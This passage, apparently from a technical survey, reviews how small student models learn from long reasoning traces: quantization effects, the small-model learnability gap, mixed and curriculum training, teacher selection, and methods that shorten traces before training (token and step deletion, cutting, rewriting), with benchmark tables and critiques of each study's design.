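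A perfect stopping rule with access to the right answers would have raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the smaller student and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the larger one, while saving 39% of the tokens. For these students on these problems, overthinking therefore wastes many tokens but lowers accuracy only slightly.

The balance changes when developers compress a student too much. *Quantization* compresses a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits to save memory, and AWQ, GPTQ and FlatQuant are methods for doing this. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify the same 1.5-billion-parameter student's errors on MATH-500 and counted those in which the model reached the right answer but did not give it as its final answer.

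| Version of the student | Accuracy | Average tokens | Errors | Right answer reached, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 85.6% | 5,200 | 72 | 19 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 71.6% | 6,800 | 142 | 39 |
| FlatQuant, 4-bit | 66.4% | 8,000 | 168 | 64 |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 47.0% | 23,400 | 265 | 139 |

At full precision, the student lost a right answer on 19 of 500 problems (3.8%), close to Zhou and colleagues' 3.4% despite the different method. With 3-bit AWQ, it did so on 28% of the problems. That count includes responses that never settled on a final answer, so endless thinking probably accounts for part of the increase. Milder compression did little harm, with a rate of 3.1% when Zhou and colleagues ran the student with 4-bit parameters. 3-bit AWQ harmed larger students much less.

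Lotfi and colleagues tested what compression changes by giving the full-precision and 3-bit AWQ models the same text and comparing their next-token probabilities. These differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols and formatting. The differences were largest where the original model's probabilities were already spread over several tokens. A small change there can start another round of checking, even though the calculations change little.

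When the researchers lowered the probability of 50 such words, the number of lost right answers fell by up to 58% in the 3-bit AWQ model and accuracy rose by up to 14.2 points. Lowering the probability of random tokens did not reduce these errors. So at least in a heavily compressed student, some of the hesitation causes wrong answers and is not just a sign of a hard problem.

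## When long traces make small students worse

Even without compression, training on long traces can leave a student less accurate than training on short ones would, if the student is small enough or trains on too few examples. Sometimes the student ends up less accurate than it was before training.

### Long and short traces for the same problems

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, had two 32-billion-parameter models attempt the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces, and the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short solutions. They kept the problems that both models solved and trained ten instruction-tuned students separately on the long traces and the short solutions. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with gaps calculated from unrounded scores.

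| Student size | Long traces | Short traces | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |

The four Llama students showed the same pattern, with gaps of −3.7 points at 1 billion parameters, −0.6 at 3 billion, +3.7 at 8 billion and +3.8 at 70 billion. The researchers call this the small model learnability gap.

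The crossing point is less certain than it looks in the table. AIME counts for a fifth of the average, so each of its 30 problems is worth 0.67 points. The 7-billion-parameter student solved two more of them after training on long traces, which accounts for 1.3 points of its 1.7-point gain. The 1.5-billion-parameter student's loss is much more consistent, as it lost 7 to 11 points on each of the other four benchmarks. The largest Qwen student gained mainly on hard problems, improving by 30 points on AIME but only 2.4 on MATH.

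Small students may do worse with long traces partly because they know less about the subject. The gap was much smaller for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which Alibaba trained specifically for mathematics, than for the general model of the same size. DeepSeek also started its smallest student from a mathematics model, which may have helped that student benefit from R1's traces.

### Mixing long and short traces

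Li, Yue and colleagues addressed this problem by training on one long trace for every four short ones. Trained on this mix, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9%, compared with 43.4% when trained on short traces alone and 40.3% on long ones alone. Its responses averaged 1,249 tokens, compared with 576 for the short-trace student and 3,385 for the long-trace student. In one example, the long-trace student kept repeating its thoughts and never stopped, the short-trace student got the answer wrong, and the student trained on the mix considered an alternative and answered correctly.

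Only one in five training traces was long, but the long ones made up about 60% of the tokens if the traces differed in length as much as the students' responses did.

The gain may not depend on long traces. When the researchers instead mixed solutions from two ordinary teachers, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion, the same student scored 45.8%. They also found the best share, one in five, using the same benchmarks on which they reported the gain, so the reported gain is probably too high.

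*Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) and *MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later tried the same mix of long and short traces. Each study used its own benchmarks, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Student | Short | Long | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 43.4 | 40.3 | 45.9 |
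| Li, Yue and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.1 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 26.7 | 20.1 | 25.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 26.1 | 20.8 | 25.9 |
| Lan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 37.8 | 32.3 | 34.6 |
| Lan and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.7 | 27.7 | 28.6 |

In both later studies, the mix beat long traces alone but not short traces alone. These studies used different reasoning teachers and averaged several sampled responses per problem, whereas Li, Yue and colleagues used a single greedy response. Mixing therefore limits the harm from long traces, but it won't necessarily beat training on short traces alone.

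Jiang and colleagues got better results by ordering the material. Their students first learned from ordinary solutions to easier problems and from a reasoning model's direct answers to the hardest ones. They saw explicit reasoning only in a second round, on the hardest problems, from a teacher that couldn't use words such as "wait". The two students reached 28.4% and 28.0%, about two points more than with short traces alone, but the extra round also gave them more training. When Lan and colleagues tested a curriculum of this kind, both of their students did worse than with short traces.

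### An early fall and a later recovery

All of these experiments used at most 7,500 problems. To test the effect of more data, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, built six training sets of 8,000 to 220,000 examples from a public collection of R1's traces. They trained nine instruction-tuned students on each set and compared their scores before and after training. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (an easier competition) and MATH-500, at a temperature of 0.6.

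Training on 8,000 traces lowered accuracy in all three model families tested. Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 50% to 45%, and Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original 24%. Accuracy rose again as the training sets grew, and larger students recovered sooner. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its original score after 16,000 traces, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was slightly above its own after 32,000. The smallest Qwen and Gemma students never regained their original scores. After 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24%.

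Response length moved in the opposite direction, rising sharply after the smallest training set and then falling as students saw more traces. Luo and colleagues think that students first pick up the style of the traces and only later the reasoning. On MATH-500, reflection, such as a decision to double-check, appeared in under 5% of the Qwen students' responses before training and about 75% after training on 8,000 examples. In the students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, responses with reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without it, though harder problems may account for part of the difference.

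The recovery may not come from the additional traces alone, because Luo and colleagues also raised the batch size (the number of examples behind each update of the student's parameters) from 8 for the smallest set to 128 for the two largest. They kept the learning rate the same, and by their settings every student received about 3,000 to 4,000 updates. But updates with the smallest set were much noisier because each depended on only eight examples. Some of the early fall may come from this noise rather than from the shortage of traces.

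The early damage persisted during RL. Luo and colleagues trained three of the Qwen students, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, further using GRPO and a reward for correct answers. Throughout this stage, students that had seen 8,000 traces were less accurate and wrote longer responses than students that had seen none. Those that had seen 128,000 traces improved faster and finished highest, even the 0.5-billion-parameter student, whose score had fallen during distillation. RL raised its score by more than 60%, to 13% above the baseline. A student's score straight after distillation can therefore mislead a developer who plans to add RL.

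### How errors accumulate

Luo and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to errors that build up over a long response. Suppose that each step of a solution is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that one wrong step spoils the answer. A solution with $n$ steps is then right with probability

$$P = p^n$$

With $p = 0.99$, a 20-step solution succeeds 82% of the time and a 200-step solution only 13% of the time. To succeed 82% of the time over 200 steps, the student would need $p = 0.999$, which means a tenth as many errors per step.

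To test this on simpler problems, the researchers generated 400 arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations each. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 3,600 tokens per expression, up from 600, and its accuracy dropped by 30%. Accuracy recovered gradually as the model was trained on more traces, as it had on the mathematics benchmarks.

One of the expressions was (14 × 21 × 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60, which equals 11,440. Qwen2.5-3B solved it before training. After 8,000 traces, it correctly reached 11,250, then added 50 and got 11,290 instead of 11,300. It rechecked the sum several times and kept making the same mistake. When it tried adding the numbers in a different order, it made a new mistake and got 11,340. It finally answered 11,430. After 64,000 traces, the model also rechecked the sum repeatedly, but it got 11,440 each time.

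The formula is too pessimistic about long traces, because many of their steps are not links in a single chain. A mistake in an approach that the model abandons need not affect the answer, and a recheck can repair an earlier mistake. If a student with $p = 0.99$ repairs nine errors out of ten, it leaves an error behind in only one step in a thousand. Its chance of success over 200 steps is then

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

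which is the same as for 20 steps without any repairs. Checking can also do damage. If the student spoils one correct step in every 200, its chance of success falls to about 30%. Long traces therefore help students whose checks remove more errors than they add. The 3-billion-parameter student's checks did little good after 8,000 traces because they mostly repeated its mistake.

Real models can do better on long chains than a per-step reliability of 0.99 would allow. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen open models by giving them a starting fact and up to 128 rules of the form "if A then B", then asking whether the last statement was true. At 0.99 per step, a model would complete 128 steps without an error 28% of the time. R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student answered 70% of these questions correctly, its 7-billion-parameter Qwen student answered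 95% correctly, and most of the other models answered all of them correctly. But the correct answer was always "True", so a model could score well without following the chain. The ordinary models could also write only 128 tokens, too few to spell out every step.

### At what size long traces pay

The two main studies measure drops in performance against different baselines. Li, Yue and colleagues compare students trained on long traces with students trained on short ones, whereas Luo and colleagues compare the same students before and after training. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) made both comparisons in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* by repeating Li, Yue and colleagues' experiment and also testing the students before this training. In most cases, students did worse after training on either kind of trace than before. A positive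 gap for a student with 7 billion parameters may therefore mean only that long traces did less damage than short ones.

With about 8,000 examples, long traces start to beat short ones somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters, but even a student with 14 billion may be better off without training on either. Students with 32 billion parameters can gain from less data. Li, Cao and colleagues' student gained from 4,618 traces. A general-purpose student with 1.5 billion parameters needed about 32,000 traces to break even. For students with 1 billion or fewer, 220,000 traces were not enough, at least without RL afterwards.

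These thresholds come from mathematics, on which ordinary instruction-tuned models have already been trained heavily. Kajitsuka and colleagues also tested 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, choosing ones where the teachers far outperformed the students. Training consistently helped on ten of them. Short traces worked better for the smallest students on only two of those ten, and the advantage shrank as student size increased. The 0.5-billion-parameter student did better with the long-trace teacher even when the researchers capped the length of its responses. Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so the results for individual tasks could easily have been different.

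Responses cut off at the token limit account for some of the losses in mathematics, but probably not most of them. Li, Yue and colleagues used greedy decoding, which makes loops more likely, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. If one in ten of the 3-billion-parameter student's responses had reached that limit, the rest would have averaged about 2,000 tokens, which is plausible. These truncated responses could explain the student's whole 3-point gap if it could otherwise have solved some of those problems.

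But loops are rarer at a temperature of 0.6, which both Jiang and colleagues and Lan and colleagues used, and their students still scored 3 to 7 points lower with long traces. In Luo and colleagues' arithmetic test, responses averaged 3,600 tokens with a limit of 16,384, so fewer than 22% of them can have reached the limit. And when Kim and colleagues made their students stop early and answer, the students regained only about 2 of the 13 points they had lost in training.

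Length may not be the main problem. Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on only the short write-ups that a reasoning model produced after its thinking. The student scored 21.4%, compared with 20.1% when trained on full traces and 26.7% when trained on an ordinary teacher's solutions. The write-ups may skip steps that the teacher worked out in its trace, which would make them hard for a small student to learn from.

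### Choosing traces to suit the student

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* has shaped general advice on choosing a teacher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the gap described in that paper as established and recommends matching the teacher to the student's current ability. Kajitsuka and colleagues recommend first checking that distillation helps the student at all. If it does, and one teacher is much stronger than the others, they recommend that teacher, mainly because it supplies more correct examples.

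Researchers have recently tried to measure the match. Lan and colleagues used weight-mixed teachers to find better training data before Kim and colleagues used them to study students' weights. Lan's team mixed the weights of QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each resulting teacher's solutions to the same 7,500 problems. The table gives the student's accuracy as a percentage.

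| Share of the short-answer model in the teacher | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (QwQ-32B) | 54.1 | 27.0 |
| 0.2 | 58.7 | 32.3 |
| 0.4 | 63.5 | 36.9 |
| 0.6 | 62.2 | 39.2 |
| 0.8 | 63.2 | 38.0 |
| 1 (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 62.2 | 35.0 |
| Best-scoring trace for each problem | 66.2 | 40.3 |

Most of the improvement came from moving away from the pure reasoning model. At shares of 0.4 and above, the differences are small compared with the variation between repeated tests.

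For the last row, the researchers chose one correct trace per problem from the teachers with a share of 0.2 or more. They scored each trace by

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i S_i\,(1-U_i)^4}{\sum_i S_i}$$

Here $S_i$ is the student's loss on token $i$ before training, and $U_i$ is the total probability the student gives to tokens it ranks above token $i$. The student can learn something from a token with a high loss. Such a token counts almost fully if the student still ranks it near the top, because $U_i$ is then small, but very little if the student gives other tokens much higher probability. Over seven benchmarks, the chosen traces raised the student's average to 40.2%, compared with 37.8% for short traces, and raised the Llama student's average from 30.7% to 32.9%.

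Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) arrived at a similar measure in a larger comparison, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* They had 11 reasoning models each write traces for 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five base models on each teacher's traces. They ran every pairing three times. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for four of the teachers and four of the students.

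| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 47.9 | 22.9 |

R1 was almost as good a teacher as any for the largest student, but for Qwen3-4B it was 6 points worse than a teacher with only 4 billion parameters. The best predictor of a student's final score was the average rank of the trace's tokens in the student's predictions, divided by their average loss. A low ratio means that the tokens are surprising but still among the student's top candidates. The ratio's rank correlation with the students' scores averaged 0.86 in absolute value. Loss alone was less useful because students learned little from the most familiar traces and also did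 badly with the least familiar ones.

The poor results for gpt-oss-120b are surprising, since its traces are much shorter than R1's, but they show that short traces aren't always easy for a student to learn from. They also reverse Li, Xi and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B did far better with gpt-oss traces than with R1's. That study used about 500,000 problems, a hundred times as many. A student may need many examples to adjust to an unfamiliar style before it benefits from that style's directness. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also differ in other ways.

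Yang and colleagues found that the choice of teacher still matters for a newer small base model such as Qwen3-4B. All 11 teachers were reasoning models, so the results don't show whether it would learn more from short traces. Most direct comparisons of long and short traces still use Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 students from 2024. The minimum size at which students benefit from long traces has probably fallen since then. After training on the same R1 traces, Qwen3-4B scored 55.8%, while the older, larger Qwen2.5-7B scored only 47.3%.

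## Methods that shorten traces before training

Besides choosing a suitable teacher, a developer can shorten the traces before the student trains on them. The loss function stays the same, but ideally the student's responses become shorter too. Some methods shorten a teacher's traces, while others train a model that already reasons at length on shortened versions of its own traces.

### One trace shortened in ten ways

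The following problem and its trace are invented. Mia buys 7 packs of pens, some with 6 pens and some with 10, and gets 54 pens. How many packs of ten did she buy?

1. Mia has 7 packs, some of 6 pens and some of 10, and 54 pens in total.
2. Maybe guessing works. Five packs of ten and two of six make 62 pens.
3. That is too many, and guessing could take a while.
4. Let x be the number of packs of ten. Then there are 7 − x packs of six.
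5. So 10x + 6(7 − x) = 54.
6. That gives 42 + 4x = 54, so x = 3.
7. Wait, let me check. 3 × 10 + 4 × 6 = 54, which is right.
8. Alternatively, start with seven packs of six, which is 42 pens.
9. The other 12 pens, at 4 extra per pack of ten, make 3 packs.
10. Both methods give 3, so the answer is 3.

| Method | What the student would train on |
|---|---|
| Delete unimportant tokens | Fragments of all ten steps, such as "x number packs ten, 7 − x packs six" |
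| Delete the most predictable 80% of steps | Two steps, perhaps 2 and 4, with a marker in place of each of the others |
| Delete the verification | Steps 1 to 6 and step 10 |
| Keep the first half | Roughly steps 1 to 4, without an answer |
| Keep the first and last quarters | Steps 1, 2, 9 and 10 |
| Stop at the first right answer | Steps 1 to 6 |
| Rewrite the whole trace | "With x packs of ten, 10x + 6(7 − x) = 54, so x = 3." |
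| Rewrite it in chunks | All ten steps in fewer words |
| Choose the shortest correct attempt | A different attempt, if a shorter one was correct |
| Train on both lengths | All ten steps and a short solution |

Some of these shortened traces have gaps. Keeping only the first and last quarters removes the equation, and deleting the verification leaves the last step referring to two methods when only one remains.

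### Deleting tokens

Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TokenSkip*, had ordinary instruction-tuned models train on shortened versions of their own solutions. The *compression ratio* is the length of a shortened trace divided by its original length, so a lower ratio means stronger compression. The method has four steps:

1. The model solves the training problems of GSM8K or MATH, and the researchers keep the correct solutions.
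2. LLMLingua-2, a small language model trained on GPT-4's judgments, reads each solution and estimates the probability that each token is important. Equations tend to score high and connecting words such as "so" and "since" low.
3. For each solution, the researchers pick a ratio between 0.5 and 1 at random and keep that share of the tokens, taking the highest-scoring ones in their original order.
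4. They write the ratio after the question and fine-tune the model to produce the shortened solution and the unchanged answer.

The user can then set the ratio in the prompt. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct went from 313 tokens to 181 and lost less than 0.4 points of accuracy. At a ratio of 0.5, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 213 tokens to 113, but its accuracy dropped from 86.2% to 78.2%. When the researchers asked the original Llama model to use half as many words, it still wrote 189 tokens.

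The method stops working well at ratios below 0.5. When Xia and colleagues added ratios of 0.3 and 0.4 to the training data, the model no longer kept to the requested length.

*TokenSkip* did not test reasoning models with long traces, and others have found that the method does badly there. In *EPiC*, Jia, Reisizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on R1 traces from which TokenSkip had removed half the tokens. The student scored 81.0% on MATH-500, compared with 90.2% after training on full traces and 82.6% before any training. Its responses were also about 50% longer than those of the student trained on full traces.

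One reason may be that the shortened text no longer reads like language. In *R1-Compress*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured how well R1's 14-billion-parameter student could predict it. The average loss per token was 0.41 on R1's original traces and 0.87 on TokenSkip's versions, so the typical probability of a token fell from about 66% to 42%. The loss rose partly because deleting predictable tokens leaves the ones that are harder to predict. But the shortened traces also contained broken phrases such as "of function" and often lacked the words that connect one step to the next.

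### Deleting steps

Deleting whole steps keeps the remaining sentences intact. The difficulty is deciding which steps the student can do without. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, delete the ones that the model was most certain about as it wrote them. They measure this with *step entropy*:

$$H(S_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{M_i} H(t_{i,j}), \qquad H(t_{i,j}) = -\sum_{w \in V} p(w \mid c_{i,j}) \log_2 p(w \mid c_{i,j})$$

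Here $S_i$ is a step with $M_i$ tokens, $t_{i,j}$ is its token at position $j$, $c_{i,j}$ is all the text before that token, and $V$ is the model's vocabulary. A token adds 0 bits if the model gives it a probability of 1, and 1 bit if the model splits the probability equally between two options. The sum is lower for short steps, so the researchers also define a version divided by $M_i$.

Their justification is a bound on how much a step can reveal about the answer $A$ beyond what the other steps already contain:

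$$I(S_i; A \mid \text{all other steps}) \le H(S_i)$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information between the step and the answer. A step that is almost certain given the text before it can add little information about the answer. However, the bound doesn't account for whether writing the step helps a model compute the answer. In the invented trace, x = 3 follows from the equation in step 5, so step 6 may have very low entropy, but a small model may still need to write it out to find the answer.

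Li, Zhong and colleagues first tested the idea without training. They took finished traces from R1's 7-billion-parameter student, used a skip marker to replace the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy, and had the model answer at once. Accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at 88.2%. The deleted steps were mostly short, so this removed only 30% of the tokens. On a separate set of 50 problems, deleting the steps with the highest entropy lowered accuracy immediately.

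Shortening a trace after the model has written it in full saves no computation. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the same model on its own shortened traces to teach it to write the skip marker instead of a predictable step. The table shows the results.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5 | 78.5 | 298 | 170 |
| MATH-500 | 88.2 | 85.9 | 3,704 | 2,776 |
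| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 56.7 | 15,843 | 9,231 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7 | 30.0 | 18,203 | 11,772 |

A later RL stage that rewarded skipping shortened the responses further. The method reduces accuracy most on the hardest problems, although the AIME scores are rough. A single attempt at each of 30 problems can't produce a score of 35.7%, so the researchers apparently left some problems out.

It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from deleting steps. The researchers dropped every training example longer than 4,096 tokens, which reduced the set from 130,000 examples to 70,000. Training only on the shorter traces may shorten the student model's responses even if no steps are deleted, and the study has no comparison that tests this.

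### Deleting steps by their role

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, choose which steps to prune by how they fit into the argument. Their method, Prune-on-Logic, starts from R1's traces for about 17,000 problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro separates reasoning steps from connecting phrases such as "Let's simplify this", then identifies the earlier steps that each reasoning step depends on. These dependencies form a graph with arrows from each step to the steps that build on it.

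A step is a candidate for deletion only if it has exactly one arrow in and one arrow out, so that removing it breaks a single link. The researchers score each candidate by

$$\text{score}_i = \text{PPL}_{\text{without } i} - \text{PPL}_{\text{with } i}$$

where PPL is the student's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token, on the passage that leads from the step to its successor. A low score means that the student can predict the passage about as well without the step. The method deletes the lowest-scoring steps, either from the whole trace or only from its reasoning or its verification.

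The students were a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both distilled from R1. Both already reasoned at length. The table compares their average accuracy on five benchmarks after further training on full and pruned traces, with the change in response length in brackets.

| Training traces | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 57.0 | 57.7 |
| All verification steps deleted | 63.0 (−10%) | 62.9 (−6%) |
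| All core reasoning steps deleted | 41.5 (−82%) | 38.1 (−63%) |
| All steps deleted | 18.1 (−89%) | 10.4 (−90%) |

Deleting verification raised accuracy but saved few tokens. The small saving fits Li, Xi and colleagues' finding that explicit checking made up less than 5% of the steps in R1's traces.

The gain in accuracy is less certain. More than 70% of it came from two small competition benchmarks, AMC 2023 and AIME, which together have about 100 problems. The Llama student also gained nothing when the researchers deleted only some of the verification steps, scoring between 53.6% and 57.1%. The best result came from deleting every verification step, which doesn't require a perplexity score to choose among them, so it does not show that the score works.

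Deleting only the connecting phrases within the verification lowered the Llama student's average to 31.8%. The student still solved 81.3% of MATH-500 but only 2.5% of AMC 2023, which is not much harder. The deletion therefore seems more likely to have damaged the format of its answers than its ability to reason.

### Cutting traces

Cutting is simpler because it doesn't require scoring each step. In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) kept only the first half of the tokens in each training example, counting the question, trace and answer together. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on traces from R1 and QwQ. The loss gave equal weight to predicting the next token and matching the token probabilities of a larger Qwen3 model.

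Across five datasets, students trained on only the first half of each example kept on average about 91% of the AIME accuracy they reached with full examples. Training on first halves took about half the time, and in one setting it needed 36.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 68.2. Training on second halves worked much worse. GPT-5.1 located the first appearance of the correct answer near the middle of the examples, so the first half usually contained most of the work towards it.

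Students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters did not reliably score higher after training than before, whatever share of the text they saw. All examples were shorter than 4,000 tokens, so the result may not hold for the much longer traces that R1 writes on hard problems. The method's main benefit is that training takes less compute. A student that sees only the first halves of traces gets almost no examples of how to end one, so there is little reason to expect it to write shorter responses.

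EPiC, the method of Jia and colleagues, keeps the start and end of each trace and removes the middle. For a trace with $n$ steps, where $\tau$ is the share to keep, EPiC keeps the first $\lfloor \tau n/2 \rfloor$ steps and the last $\lfloor \tau n/2 \rfloor$. The idea is that a trace starts with an interpretation of the problem, continues with exploration and ends by converging on a solution, and that the exploration is the least useful part for training the student.

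With $\tau = 0.5$, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 93,000 R1 traces. Training took 34.0 hours, compared with 51.9 for full traces. Accuracy on MATH-500 was the same, at 90.2%, but on AIME 2024 it dropped from 46.7% to 40.0%, a difference of two problems. Keeping only the first half of the steps gave 33.3% on AIME and 89.6% on MATH-500.

The middle of the trace mattered little on MATH-500. In another test, the researchers replaced everything in the middle half except words such as "wait" with random sentences from Wikipedia, and the student still scored 89.4%.

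But the student's responses hardly became shorter. They averaged 3,109 tokens on MATH-500, compared with 3,213 after training on full traces, even though EPiC had removed half the steps from the training traces. This is probably because EPiC keeps the last quarter of each trace, where the reasoning model often rechecks an answer it already has, so the student still learns to continue after its first answer. The student may also need to do the exploration that the training text omits before it can write a conclusion.

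### Stopping at the first right answer

Removing the rechecks should have more effect on the length of the student's own traces. *STOP* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ends each training trace at the first correct answer. A reasoning model makes four attempts at each of 1,000 problems, and the researchers keep a correct attempt of medium length. They split it at sentences that begin with words such as "But", "So" or "Alternatively". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, labels the role of each piece and finds the first one that correctly answers the question. The researchers delete everything after that piece and fine-tune the original reasoning model on the shortened traces.

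If the model's first answer was wrong, the later correction stays in the trace, so the training data still includes examples of useful checking. The table shows percentage accuracy for R1's 7-billion-parameter student, with average tokens in brackets. The last two rows use traces from R1-0528 instead of the student's own.

| Training traces | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 (3,678) | 36.7 (10,848) |
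| Own, full | 87.6 (2,989) | 53.3 (9,784) |
| Own, cut at a random point | 81.8 (1,992) | 23.3 (8,069) |
| Own, cut at the first right answer | 86.8 (2,118) | 46.7 (7,716) |
| R1-0528's, full | 27.8 (6,436) | 6.7 (14,854) |
| R1-0528's, cut at the first right answer | 54.0 (4,512) | 10.0 (13,574) |

The model used 42% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and lost one point of accuracy. Part of the saving came from training on its own correct attempts, which shortened responses by 19% even when the attempts were not cut. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 used 36% fewer tokens on MATH-500 with almost no loss of accuracy, but only 19% fewer on AIME, where it solved one fewer problem.

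The method fails with another model's traces, at least with only 1,000 examples. Training on full traces from R1-0528 severely lowered the student's performance on MATH-500, and shortening those traces recovered less than half of the loss. The drop resembles the early fall in accuracy that Luo, Li and colleagues saw after training on 8,000 R1 traces, although their students had not yet learned to write long traces.

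### Rewriting traces with another model

A second language model can shorten a trace without leaving gaps. In *C3oT*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite human-written solutions as briefly as possible while keeping the key information. They then trained Llama 2 students on both versions, pairing the long one with a prompt for detailed reasoning and the short one with a prompt for the briefest possible reasoning. After training, the student always gets the prompt for brief reasoning.

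When trained on both long and short solutions, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 36.9% on GSM8K with reasoning 57% shorter than when it trained on long solutions alone, which gave 37.4%. Training only on short solutions gave 31.0%. Kang and colleagues conclude that the student learns to reason from the long solutions and can still use that ability when it writes short ones. But training on both also doubled the number of examples, which may account for some of the gain over short-only training.

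These were short solutions that predated reasoning models, and the same approach fails on R1's traces. When Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rewrite 3,620 R1 traces with C3oT's prompt, only 442 rewrites kept the original answer. Reflective words such as "wait" fell from 18.7 per trace to 0.15. A Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct student scored 65.8% on MATH-500 after training on rewritten traces, compared with 88.0% after training on full traces and 79.8% before training.

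Their own method, R1-Compress, rewrites a trace piece by piece:

1. It splits the trace at blank lines into chunks of at least about 50 words.
2. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes eight shorter versions of each chunk. The prompt tells it to keep every step, including checks and mistakes.
3. The method discards the longest versions.
4. From the rest, R1's 14-billion-parameter student picks the version most likely to follow the problem and the chunks already chosen.

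If $\hat{c}_i$ is a version of chunk $i$ and $x$ is the problem, the last step chooses

$$\hat{c}_i^{\,*} = \arg\max_{\hat{c}_i} \; \pi(\hat{c}_i \mid x, \hat{c}_1^{\,*}, \dots, \hat{c}_{i-1}^{\,*})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the selecting model. This search matters. When the researchers picked versions at random instead, the 14-billion-parameter student's score on MATH-500 was 81.2%, compared with 84.8% with the search.

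The researchers began with 5,000 R1 traces and kept 2,513 after removing very long traces, rewrites that changed the answer, and rewrites with extreme compression ratios. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with average token counts in brackets.

| Benchmark | Full R1 traces | R1-Compress |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 93.0 (3,147) | 92.4 (2,661) |
| AIME 2024 | 50.7 (10,541) | 43.3 (10,747) |
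| GPQA Diamond | 61.1 (8,054) | 59.1 (6,963) |

On MATH-500 this is a saving of 15%. Wang and colleagues report about 20%, but they count only correct responses, which can overstate the saving because it leaves out long incorrect ones. On AIME the student's correct responses became shorter, but its total response length did not fall, and its score dropped by seven points. The researchers explain that the student writes more when it gets a problem wrong.

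DRP and LiteCoT also rewrite traces with a second model. DRP first splits each trace into steps according to the skill each step uses, and LiteCoT adjusts the length of the rewrite to the difficulty of the problem.

### Choosing the shortest correct attempt

If a model sometimes writes short traces by itself, a developer can select those instead of rewriting long ones. The developer samples several attempts at each problem and trains the student on the shortest correct one. The attempts can come from a teacher or from the student itself. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model on its own concise solutions, collected by sampling many attempts and by showing the model short examples.

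In Hassid and colleagues' experiment, the shortest of 20 attempts by R1's 32-billion-parameter student had about half as many thinking tokens as a randomly chosen one. The shortest attempt is also complete and in the model's own style, so it has none of the gaps that deletion leaves.

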